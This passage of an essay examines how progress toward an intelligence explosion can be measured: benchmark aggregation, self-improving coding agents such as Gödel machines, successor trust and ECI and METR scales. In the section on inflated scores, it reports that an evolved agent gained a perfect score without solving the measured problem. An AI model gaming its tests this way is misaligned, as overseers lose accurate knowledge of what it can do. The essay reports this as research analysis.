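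Another common method gives each machine points for its place on each benchmark, but it breaks the second condition. Suppose that X beats Y on three benchmarks and Y beats X on two. With one point for each win, X leads by 3 to 2. A third machine, Z, then enters the comparison and comes last on the first three benchmarks and between Y and X on the other two. With two points for first place and one for second, X has 6 points and Y has 7, so Y now leads although neither X nor Y has changed.

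A company could therefore lose first place on a leaderboard because a competitor released a mediocre model. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) cites Zhang and Hardt, who used Arrow's theorem to identify a trade-off between the diversity of a benchmark's tasks and the stability of its rankings. This is awkward for measuring general ability, because such a measure needs a wide variety of tasks.

We can still compare machines if we relax the theorem's conditions. If the sizes of the scores count, a weighted average meets all three conditions once "scores" replaces "order" in their wording. But someone then has to decide how many points on one benchmark are worth a point on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) points out that a plain average assumes the scores are all of the same kind. It offers voting rules as an alternative, and examines when one system beats every other in pairwise votes.

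We can also give up the full ranking. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) considers this option for methods of solving mathematical problems. Dominance is the simplest partial ranking. It meets all three of Arrow's conditions but leaves some pairs unranked.

Some sets of benchmark results always give a consistent order under majority voting. *Beyond Arrow* looks for cases where the models can be arranged in a line so that each benchmark ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of benchmarks, majority votes then can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The order is also consistent if all the benchmarks rank the models the same way.

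### Programs that beat each other in a circle

Head-to-head results may not produce a ranking, even in games, where we can compare two programs by having them play each other. In rock, paper, scissors, a program that always plays rock beats one that always plays scissors, which beats one that always plays paper, which beats the first. Each wins one match and loses one, so all three have the same Elo rating. The ratings wrongly predict an even chance in every match, since the same program always wins each pairing.

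In 2018 and 2019, David Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind showed how to separate a table of results between programs into a part that ratings can describe and a part made of cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A program that trains only to beat its latest opponent may go round a cycle without getting better overall. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues proposed in 2020 that many real games are shaped like a spinning top, with few cycles among the weakest players, many at middling levels and few near perfect play.

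Later work on Go found a cycle that involved a superhuman program. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won nearly all its games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. Its wins over KataGo therefore don't make it the better Go player overall.

If "better" means only that each machine beats the one before, the last machine in a long chain of improvements might be no better than the first. Testing each new machine against many earlier ones, and against humans, makes this much easier to notice.

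### Which abilities have to grow

An intelligence explosion doesn't require every ability to grow. In the version of Chalmers's argument with G and H, each machine only has to be better than the last at creating successors. Suppose that three generations score 100, 110 and 121 at designing AI but 100, 95 and 90 at understanding images. Each new generation is worse at understanding images, but the chain can continue because each scores 10% higher than the last at designing AI. If the scores rose on everything except AI design, the machines would look more impressive, but the chain might stop at the next generation.

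Designing AI itself takes a mixture of abilities, including programming and choosing which experiments to run. But the goal of building a successor gives us a reason to combine them in a particular way, and a general measure of intelligence has no such goal to guide it. Suppose that a design project works only if the research plan and the code are both right, and that the two succeed independently. Machine D, which gets the code right 90 per cent of the time and the plan right 40 per cent of the time, then completes 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent of its projects. Machine E, which gets each right 70 per cent of the time, completes 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent. E is the better designer, even though D has a higher average when programming is given a weight of 0.7.

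In such a project, the weakest ability matters most. Raising D's programming score from 90 to 100 would increase its completed projects only from 36 to 40 per cent, while raising its planning score from 40 to 50 would increase them to 45 per cent. Weak abilities are harmless if they play no part in AI design, but one that is essential to the work can hold back the whole chain. The essential abilities may also change. If the best way to improve AI shifts from better code to better chips, programming skill will matter less than it did a generation earlier.

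How far growth in AI design would spread to other abilities depends partly on which of Epoch AI's two worlds we live in. In the deep world, a better general learner would improve at most things at once. In the contingent world, each ability would need separate work. Machines that were very good at designing AI could do much of that work themselves, so growth could still be broad.

Some abilities require information that design skill can't supply. Kelly points out that nobody can cure cancer or discover how cells age just by thinking about the existing literature, because someone still has to do the experiments. Better machines might choose those experiments well and need fewer of them, but progress in medicine could still fall far behind progress in AI design because researchers would have to wait for cells to grow and follow patients over time.

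## How a self-modifying program decides that its successor is better

An intelligence explosion requires each machine to be better than the last at creating successors. A program that rewrites its own code needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep, and this rule is its working definition of improvement. The program might accept a change only after proving that the change helps, favour versions that score well on a test, or favour versions whose descendants score well.

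### Proving that a change will pay

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One interacts with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. They describe the machine's hardware and starting code, the resources each computation uses, what its makers know about the environment, and a utility function, *u*, which measures the machine's expected performance. In Schmidhuber's main example, *u* is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life.

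Before the machine switches to a new program, the searcher has to prove what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

*u*(switch to the new program now) > *u*(keep the present program and go on searching).

The right-hand side includes everything the machine might find later. Suppose that a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 120 but delete the proof searcher, while continuing to search would give an expected reward of 150. The target theorem is then false, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it and keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that it is worth more than waiting for an alternative.

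The proof only has to establish which side of the inequality is larger. If the machine can show that doubling the speed of a subroutine will save more time than the change takes, it doesn't need to calculate the value of either side, so the rule doesn't measure how much better the successor is. Schmidhuber also describes a version with ≥ in place of >, which accepts any change that provably does no harm, so that machine could keep rewriting itself forever without getting better.

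"Optimal" is relative to the axioms and the utility function. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If the axioms include the false assumption that the machine's battery never runs down, the machine might prove that a rewrite is worthwhile even though it would soon leave the machine without power.

The utility function can be anything the machine's makers can write down formally. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts with a computable version of AIXI that takes a very long time to set itself up. The environment gives the highest reward for pressing a lever repeatedly, and a short proof shows that the machine should interrupt the set-up and start pressing. This is an improvement according to the machine's utility function, but the machine has given up a very general problem solver, so its universal intelligence would presumably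 fall.

The rule also rejects some good changes. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided that a program can list the axioms. The machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, or can't prove in the time available. For real AI systems, this would exclude nearly every change. As Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, an extra tool may help or confuse a coding program, depending on the underlying model's training. No known axioms about language models would let the machine prove which will happen.

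### Selecting by test score

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts from a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The language model never changes. The agent can rewrite only the code around it, known as the scaffold, which contains its tools, instructions and working methods. Each round has four steps:

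1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score improves an agent's chances, and so does having few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test attempts, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

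A low score doesn't remove an agent from the archive, though it makes offspring less likely. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only higher scores would have ended that line.

The researchers ran the system on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real Python projects, for 80 rounds over about two weeks. The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes included a more precise editing tool and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and then has a model choose the best. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the later agents were better at modifying code.

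The researchers tested the best agents under new conditions, without changing them further, to check that the gains were not specific to one test or one model.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evolved on SWE-bench, then run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 3.5 | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, then run with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, then tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
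| Evolved on Polyglot, then tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agents kept an advantage in every case, so they had not just adapted to particular questions. But the advantage varied widely. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained 16.5 points there and only 4.5 on SWE-bench.

### When the score rises without the intended gain

The Polyglot run also shows how selection can exaggerate progress. On the 50 tasks the system used to compare agents, the score rose by 24 points, from 14 to 38 per cent. On the full benchmark, the same agent gained only 16.5 points. Some of the difference may be luck, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate. Some of the agent's modifications may also have helped more on those 50 tasks than on others.

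A score can also rise because an agent has learned how to take the test. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues evolved agents to predict whether conferences would accept research papers. The first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Some of the early improvement came from learning the format, which the researchers distinguish from the ability to judge papers. In another experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent got a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure.

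The system's definition of improvement also relies on what its designers call a "key assumption", that an agent with a higher coding score is better at modifying itself. This is plausible because modifying an agent is a coding task. But it is close to the proportionality thesis that Chalmers's argument needs, and the system assumes it each time it uses a score to pick a parent.

### Selecting by the quality of descendants

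Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They distinguish an agent's own score from its "metaproductivity", its capacity to give rise to better agents. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants. The researchers measure an agent's metaproductivity by the score they expect from the best agent in its clade by the end of the search.

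The clade measure resembles Chalmers's G′, the highest level of a capacity in any system that a given system could create. But the clade measure includes all later generations, not just the next one.

Nobody can observe the expected value, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling the test results of an agent and all its descendants, which together form its clade. Suppose agent X has passed 12 of 20 tests and its descendants 20 of 60, while agent Y has passed 8 of 20 and its descendants 42 of 60. X's own score is higher, 60 per cent to 40, but Y's clade has passed 50 of 80 tests (62.5 per cent) and X's only 32 of 80 (40 per cent). The system would therefore usually choose Y as the next parent.

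The researchers then used completed searches to compare each agent's estimate with the score of its best descendant. They did the same for the Darwin Gödel Machine and for SICA, another self-improving coding agent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as letting the agent with the best benchmark result make the next change.

| Basis of the estimate | Correlation on SWE-bench | Correlation on Polyglot |
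|---|---:|---:|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Results of the clade (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.778 | 0.626 |

On SWE-bench, an agent's own score accounts for 8 to 20 per cent of the variation, and its clade's results account for about 61 per cent. These shares are squared correlations. The researchers left out the branch that contained the best descendant so that the estimate would not already include the answer.

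These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. If every agent counts equally, the clade estimate's advantage on SWE-bench nearly disappears (0.512 against 0.444 for SICA). On Polyglot, its advantage grows (0.873 against 0.357 for the better of the two alternatives). So the evidence that an agent's own score is a poor guide is stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

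Selecting by clade also produced slightly better agents. All three systems started with an agent that solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench tasks. After up to 800 test attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32, a difference that could easily be chance. SICA's best agent solved 30, but SICA ran into repeated errors before it had used half its attempts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the computing time of the Darwin Gödel Machine (517 processor-hours against 1,231), partly because it ran tests and modifications in parallel.

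A longer run used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On related tasks the system had never seen, the resulting agent solved 40.1 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for the initial agent.

Wang and colleagues also prove a connection with the Gödel machine. A program with access to every agent's true clade value could accept and reject changes exactly as a Gödel machine would, assuming that only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, searching for proofs uses no resources, and each change uses one unit of a fixed budget. The real system has only estimates, which are least informative for new agents. An agent with no descendants is judged only on its own results, so the rule can't identify it as a promising parent until it has produced some offspring.

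The clade measure also uses the same tests as the rule it replaces, so it has the same blind spots. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the Huxley-Gödel Machine to evolve an agent on Polyglot, where its score rose from 50.8 to 77.9 per cent. On a selection of tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the initial agent scored 16.7 per cent and the evolved agent 13.3 per cent. The fall may be chance, but the large gain on Polyglot clearly did not carry over.

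### Newer systems and other kinds of evidence

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps the clade rule but gives the agent more evidence to use when it rewrites itself. In the earlier systems, an agent usually studies one failed attempt at one task. In the new system, it can also compare its attempts at different tasks, or compare its own attempt with that of an agent from another branch of the family. With the same number of tests and modifications, Liu and colleagues reached 93.2 per cent on Polyglot and 26.7 per cent on the SWE-bench Pro tasks. Better evidence about why an agent fails seems to produce more widely useful changes.

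*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that modifies coding agents without using test scores. ELITE writes several modified versions of an agent, reads the code of each, and combines the features that seem useful and compatible into one successor. Automatic checks confirm that the successor runs, but not that it solves any tasks.

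On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the score from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent, nearly as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine (86.7) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (88.3). It finished 8.8 times faster than the first and 3.2 times faster than the second. So a language model's judgement of code can work as a rule for accepting a successor, but the researchers still needed the benchmark afterwards to learn that the agent had improved.

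*Hyperagents* tries to measure the ability to improve separately from the ability to do the task. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both of them. To measure a meta agent, the researchers hold it fixed and let it produce up to *k* new task agents. "Improvement@*k*" is how much higher the best new task agent scores than the first one. If the first scores 0.2 and the best of 50 new ones scores 0.5, improvement@50 is 0.3.

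The researchers evolved hyperagents on two tasks, reviewing papers and designing rewards for training a robot. They then asked the resulting meta agents to produce agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. These meta agents achieved a large gain on the new task, while the original meta agent's median gain was zero. The researchers also tested meta agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that they had adapted by hand for the first two tasks. That version had produced good paper reviewers, but its meta agents' gain on grading was about zero, so it had become better at reviewing papers without becoming generally better at improving agents.

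Of the measurements made in these systems, this one comes closest to capturing the capacity that the singularity argument depends on. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Their experiments used fixed tasks and an unchanging language model. The measure is in benchmark points, so a gain of 0.3 may mean something different on each task.

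### Why a designer can't fully predict a better successor

A test covers only some of the situations a successor will face. If the successor is more capable than its designer, the designer can't work out in advance what it will do in the others. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves against Garry Kasparov, because anyone who could predict them could have played as well as Deep Blue. They still had good reason to expect strong moves, since they knew the program's goal and how it searched.

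Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this kind of trust mathematically in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents". LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent tiles itself if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. The first agent would have to approve of its successors because of their goals and way of reasoning, without checking each of their actions.

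Suppose that a parent acts only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The parent's reasoning would run:

1. The successor will do something only if T proves that it is safe.
2. Whatever T proves to be safe really is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The second step is the difficult one, because the parent can use it only if T proves it. By Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T can prove S itself. If T could prove this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including "1 = 2". A consistent parent therefore can't prove that everything its axioms prove is true, so it can't approve a successor on the ground that both reason from the same axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

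The parent can trust a successor that reasons from weaker axioms if the parent's own axioms, T, are strong enough to prove that the weaker ones lead only to truths. But the successor then needs still weaker axioms for its own successor, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this obstacle, but thought they only partly solved the underlying problem. They left open what rule an agent should use when it can only assign probabilities.

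A Gödel machine seems to face the same obstacle if the value of a rewrite depends on whether the new version's later proofs are correct. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines avoid it by running the successor on test tasks and counting its successes instead of requiring a proof. This is much more practical but gives no guarantee about other tasks.

### Successors with different goals

A program that can rewrite all of its own code could also change its goal, and with it the standard for judging successors. The Gödel machine's target theorem uses its current utility function, so the machine would adopt a new goal only after proving that doing so served the current one. A machine whose goal is to design fast chips would have no reason to build a successor that aims for low power use, unless that successor would also lead to more fast chips.

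If a goal does change, by accident or through a flaw in the rule, the predecessor and successor may disagree about whether the successor is an improvement. In an invented example, three machines design chips. P aims for speed, Q for low power use and R for reliability. The table rates their chips on each quality.

| Machine | Speed | Low power use | Reliability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 90 | 30 | 60 |
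| Q | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| R | 30 | 60 | 90 |

P's standard is speed, Q's is power use, and R's is reliability. If P builds Q, Q scores higher than P on power use (90 to 30) but lower on speed (60 to 90). If Q then builds R, R scores higher than Q on reliability but lower on power use. If R then builds a copy of P, the copy scores higher than R on speed but lower on reliability. Each new machine is better than its maker by its own standard, yet after three steps the result is a copy of the first machine.

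An intelligence explosion matters to us only if the machines improve at Chalmers's H, the capacity we care about, and this standard stays the same along the whole chain.

Changing the standard can still be useful if something else stays fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which programs that do a task evolve together with the programs that judge them. In one experiment, some agents write scientific papers, for which there is no benchmark, and others review them. A single reviewer marks all the papers for a period, after which a new reviewer can replace it by doing better on a fixed set of papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.

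When the system replaces a reviewer, it deletes every score that depended on that reviewer's judgement, because keeping them would mix two standards. Writers from different periods therefore have no common score, but reviewers do, because all reviewers are scored against the same human decisions. The researchers found that reviewers could be too lenient towards AI-written papers, so a writer could score well without writing better. They corrected this by also rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted.

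Iacob and colleagues needed judges from outside the process to find out whether the writers had improved. A fixed panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the evolved writers' papers, compared with 21.8 per cent of the baseline system's. The panel judged all the writers by the same standard, but its decisions don't show whether human scientists would also prefer the new papers.

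## Comparing models when the tests keep changing

Iacob and colleagues could compare writing programs from different periods because the same panel of AI reviewers judged them all. Evaluators of commercial AI models can rarely keep one test for that long. A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models score near the maximum, because it no longer distinguishes between them. When the third version of Chollet's ARC puzzles came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model of that name scored 99.9 per cent later that year. The model also scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

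A harder test separates the new models again, but older models may score close to zero on it, so we learn little about how those models compare with one another. Models several generations apart often have no useful test in common, because the early one fails almost everything on the new test and the late one passes almost everything on the old one.

Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the best chess programs would draw game after game from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers start them from positions that favour one side. This produces winners and losers, but the programs would never have reached those positions on their own, so it isn't obvious that the games still measure the same skill.

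### Joining tests with one equation

Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models that have not taken the same tests. As Epoch AI's *Overview* explains, the index joins 41 benchmarks by using models that have taken several of them. Each model has a capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

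The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, justifies this shape by pointing to how benchmark scores have risen with computing power and over time.

We can also use the equation in reverse to calculate capability from scores. With a slope of 1, *C* − *D* is the natural logarithm of the odds of success.

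| Score | Capability minus difficulty |
|---:|---:|
| 12% | −2 |
| 27% | −1 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1 |
| 88% | 2 |
| 95% | 3 |

A model that scores 88 per cent is therefore three units more capable than one that scores 27 per cent on the same benchmark.

This example uses three invented models and two tests, both with a slope of 1. Model K scores 27 per cent on the old test. Model L scores 88 per cent on the old test and 12 per cent on the new one. Model M scores 73 per cent on the new test. L is three units above K, and M is three units above L, so M is six units above K although the two never took the same test. L's results also show that the new test is four units harder than the old one. The equation predicts that M would score over 99 per cent on the old test.

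Real benchmarks have different slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, the coloured-grid puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

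A rise in score from 27 to 88 per cent corresponds to about 37 ECI points on WeirdML but only 14 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI distinguishes well only between models whose capability is close to its difficulty. WeirdML distinguishes less sharply, but over a wider range.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for values that fit the known scores, without using release dates or computing power. The equation magnifies small differences near the ends of the scale. A rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent counts as 2.3 units, more than a rise from 50 to 88, though a handful of questions could account for it. Epoch AI therefore treats any score above 99.9 per cent as 99.9, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent.

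### Current ECI scores

Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, faster than before. Fable 5.2 scored above that trend. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contributions to AI research could speed up progress, but note that Fable 5.2's score is only one data point.

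The scale's zero and unit are conventions, so it means nothing that 174 is 16 per cent more than 150. Epoch AI originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the scale so that the same model scored 150. But according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. If so, the ECI could be used in the version of Chalmers's argument where each machine scores a fixed number of points more than the last, but not in the version that uses ratios.

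A model's score can change after release because every new result affects the whole calculation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 points for Astra, three fewer than in November. Epoch AI also revised its statistical method in the autumn, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

The revised method gives a probability that one model is more capable than another. Epoch AI put this at 72 per cent for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99 per cent for Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities concern only the order of the models, so stretching parts of the scale would not change them. They still depend on the assumption that a single number can describe each model.

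That assumption hides some differences that matter to the singularity argument. In Lee's comparison of Astra and Fable 5.1, Astra scored higher overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone. Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering benchmarks, 167 to 164. If the next generation depends mainly on good code, Fable 5.1 may be the better designer despite its lower overall score.

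A chain that starts with human designers and continues with machines requires comparing models with people, which is harder still than comparing models with each other. Most people score very well on ARC's visual puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, while many models have done the opposite, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups. Lewis expects that both IQ and the ECI would work much less well if people took the AI benchmarks and models took the IQ tests. Each scale depends on test-takers being broadly alike.

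### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a different scale. It measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

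The equation is nearly the same as Epoch AI's:

chance of success = σ(*α*(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *h* is the model's time horizon. METR knows *t* and whether the model succeeded, and finds the values of *h* and *α* that best fit the results. The logarithm of *h* takes the place of capability, and the logarithm of *t* takes the place of difficulty.

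Suppose that a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.7, with logarithms to base 2. Its expected results are:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---:|---:|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 120 minutes | 33% |
| 240 minutes | 20% |

The model's 50 per cent horizon is one hour, but its 80 per cent horizon is only 15 minutes. A claim that a model can "do one-hour tasks" is therefore incomplete without the success rate.

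Minutes have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one horizon is twice as long as another, but that doesn't mean the model with the longer horizon is twice as capable.

### One release against all earlier progress

Lewis tests the linear reading on two Anthropic models that newer ones have since overtaken. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one minor release would have added 426 minutes, more than the 293 gained by all earlier progress in AI, from nothing to Opus 4.5.

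On a logarithmic reading, the step is log₂(719/293), or 1.3 doublings. This is a large improvement for one release but not an absurd one.

The example is somewhat favourable to Lewis's case. Opus 4.6 was above the trend, and its horizon was near the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure, where the estimates are very uncertain. On the 80 per cent horizon, the step was only 40 per cent as large as all earlier progress. But the linear reading gives similar results for other models. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 is also larger than all the progress before it, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about thirty times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

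Subtracting a constant or converting minutes to hours doesn't change which gap is larger. Anyone who rejects these comparisons therefore has to use a nonlinear scale, most obviously a logarithmic one.

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, so the horizon becomes about seven times as long each year. A graph of ECI scores shows a nearly straight line, while a graph of time horizons in minutes shows a steep exponential curve, but Lewis regards them as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis.

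Chalmers's ratio argument could therefore succeed on the horizon in minutes and fail on the ECI, just as it succeeded for the doubling chain and failed for the chain's logarithm.

### Where the exponential curve comes from

METR gives every model the whole set of tasks, so we can also count how many each model solves. Lewis finds that every additional 6 per cent of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. A steady rise in the share of tasks solved therefore appears as exponential growth in the horizon, which is measured in minutes.

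This is partly a result of the equation, which sets capability equal to the logarithm of the horizon. But it also reflects an empirical finding that longer tasks are harder for models and that success falls fairly smoothly with the logarithm of task length. METR timed the people separately, so the models' results could have failed to follow the human times.

Lewis explains this by arguing that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. An adult recalls 7 × 8 much faster than a child can work it out, but may need weeks with a textbook to solve an exam problem that a doctoral student in mathematics finishes in an afternoon. Psychologists who study response times on tests commonly use a model of this kind, in which each equal increase in ability divides the time by the same factor. On this view, each equal step in difficulty multiplies the human time by the same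 factor, so equal steps in an AI model's ability multiply its horizon. The exponential growth then comes from how people do tasks, and would appear even if AI improved at a steady rate.

Some of METR's results fit this explanation. Different people's times for the same task varied by multiples rather than by a fixed number of minutes. METR's engineers were also about ten times as fast as the hired testers on tasks taken from METR's own code. The length of a task therefore depends on the kind of worker doing it.

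Timing different workers might not change the trend. If experts were twice as fast on every task, all the horizons would halve but still double as often. But if tasks that take ordinary programmers 1, 10 and 100 hours took experts 30 minutes, 2½ hours and 12½ hours, a tenfold increase in the horizon by ordinary programmers' times would be only a fivefold increase by experts' times. The choice of workers would then change the measured growth rate.

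A defender of the exponential reading can answer that employers pay for time, and that a model that can do tasks twice as long may well be twice as useful. Lewis accepts that either reading can fit the numbers. But the exponential reading has to apply to people too. It would put a doctoral student many thousands of times above a five-year-old at mathematics, so a machine could be a hundred times better than an average expert and still fall short of the best human work. Lewis illustrates the problem by asking how long an average physicist would have taken to discover general relativity in 1915.

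METR has repeatedly warned against reading too much into a horizon. Its tasks have clear instructions and results that are easy to check, and performance on them does not carry over directly to other work. A horizon of eight hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a day of someone's job. Lewis agrees with these warnings but points out that they mostly concern the level of the curve. Dividing every horizon by ten, to allow for messier work, still leaves an exponential curve.

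### How far the ECI's gaps depend on the method

The ECI's straight line also depends on modelling choices. Under the logistic curve, going from 27 to 50 per cent counts as about the same gain as going from 88 to 95 per cent. Other S-shaped curves fit benchmark data just as well but would give different gaps.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because another reasonable curve would mostly change the details. Replacing every ECI score with the model's rank hardly changes the graph, and the correlation between scores and ranks is about 0.97. But rank is a very bad measure of speed. If a company released a hundred small upgrades in a year instead of one large one, the top model's rank would rise by a hundred places instead of one, for the same total improvement. The high correlation therefore shows that the graph's general look is a weak test of whether its gaps are real.

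The more serious problem is that benchmark developers choose questions that separate current models, because a test that every model passes or every model fails can't distinguish between them. The tests therefore change along with the models they measure. If progress slowed while new benchmarks became better at separating models of nearly equal ability, scores on each new benchmark could keep climbing as fast as before. Only the slopes in Epoch AI's equation could reveal the slowdown, and the equation can estimate them only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, shifted and stretched.

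If we drop that assumption and require only that a more capable model does better on each benchmark, we can still rank the models but can't measure the gaps between them.

A stricter approach would be to use only benchmarks with the same slope. A given gain in capability would then multiply a model's odds of success by the same amount on each benchmark, which would give the size of the gain a definite meaning. Existing benchmarks have different slopes. Based on Epoch AI's slopes, a gain of 10 ECI points multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Even benchmarks with the same slope would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and those odds could be related to a skill such as mathematics in almost any way.

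In its guidance, Epoch AI is more cautious than many people who use its graph. It says a single score is meaningless without a comparison, and warns that other things we care about may not rise in proportion to the ECI. It also acknowledges that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would make some models look better than they are. To limit selective reporting, Epoch AI runs many tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards. But it treats a change in the steepness of the ECI's trend as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down, and Lewis disputes this.

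### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Both the ECI and METR's time horizons began to rise faster in 2024. The obvious explanation is reasoning models. OpenAI released the first one that September, and other companies soon followed. Two organisations using different tests found the same change at about the same time, which looks like strong confirmation.

Lewis suggests that both may have been affected by the same flaw in the tests. From 2024 onwards, benchmark designers produced many new tests, mostly of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models do best. Adding such tests to the ECI shifts its measure of general capability towards the strengths of the newer models, so their scores rise more than they would have on the old mixture.

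The slopes give this suggestion some support. On average, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks, or about twice as steep without a statistical correction that pulls the slopes towards each other. Lewis would expect steeper slopes if the new tests measured something on which the newer models differ widely. But better-made tests could also produce steeper slopes, and the slopes don't by themselves show that the acceleration is false.

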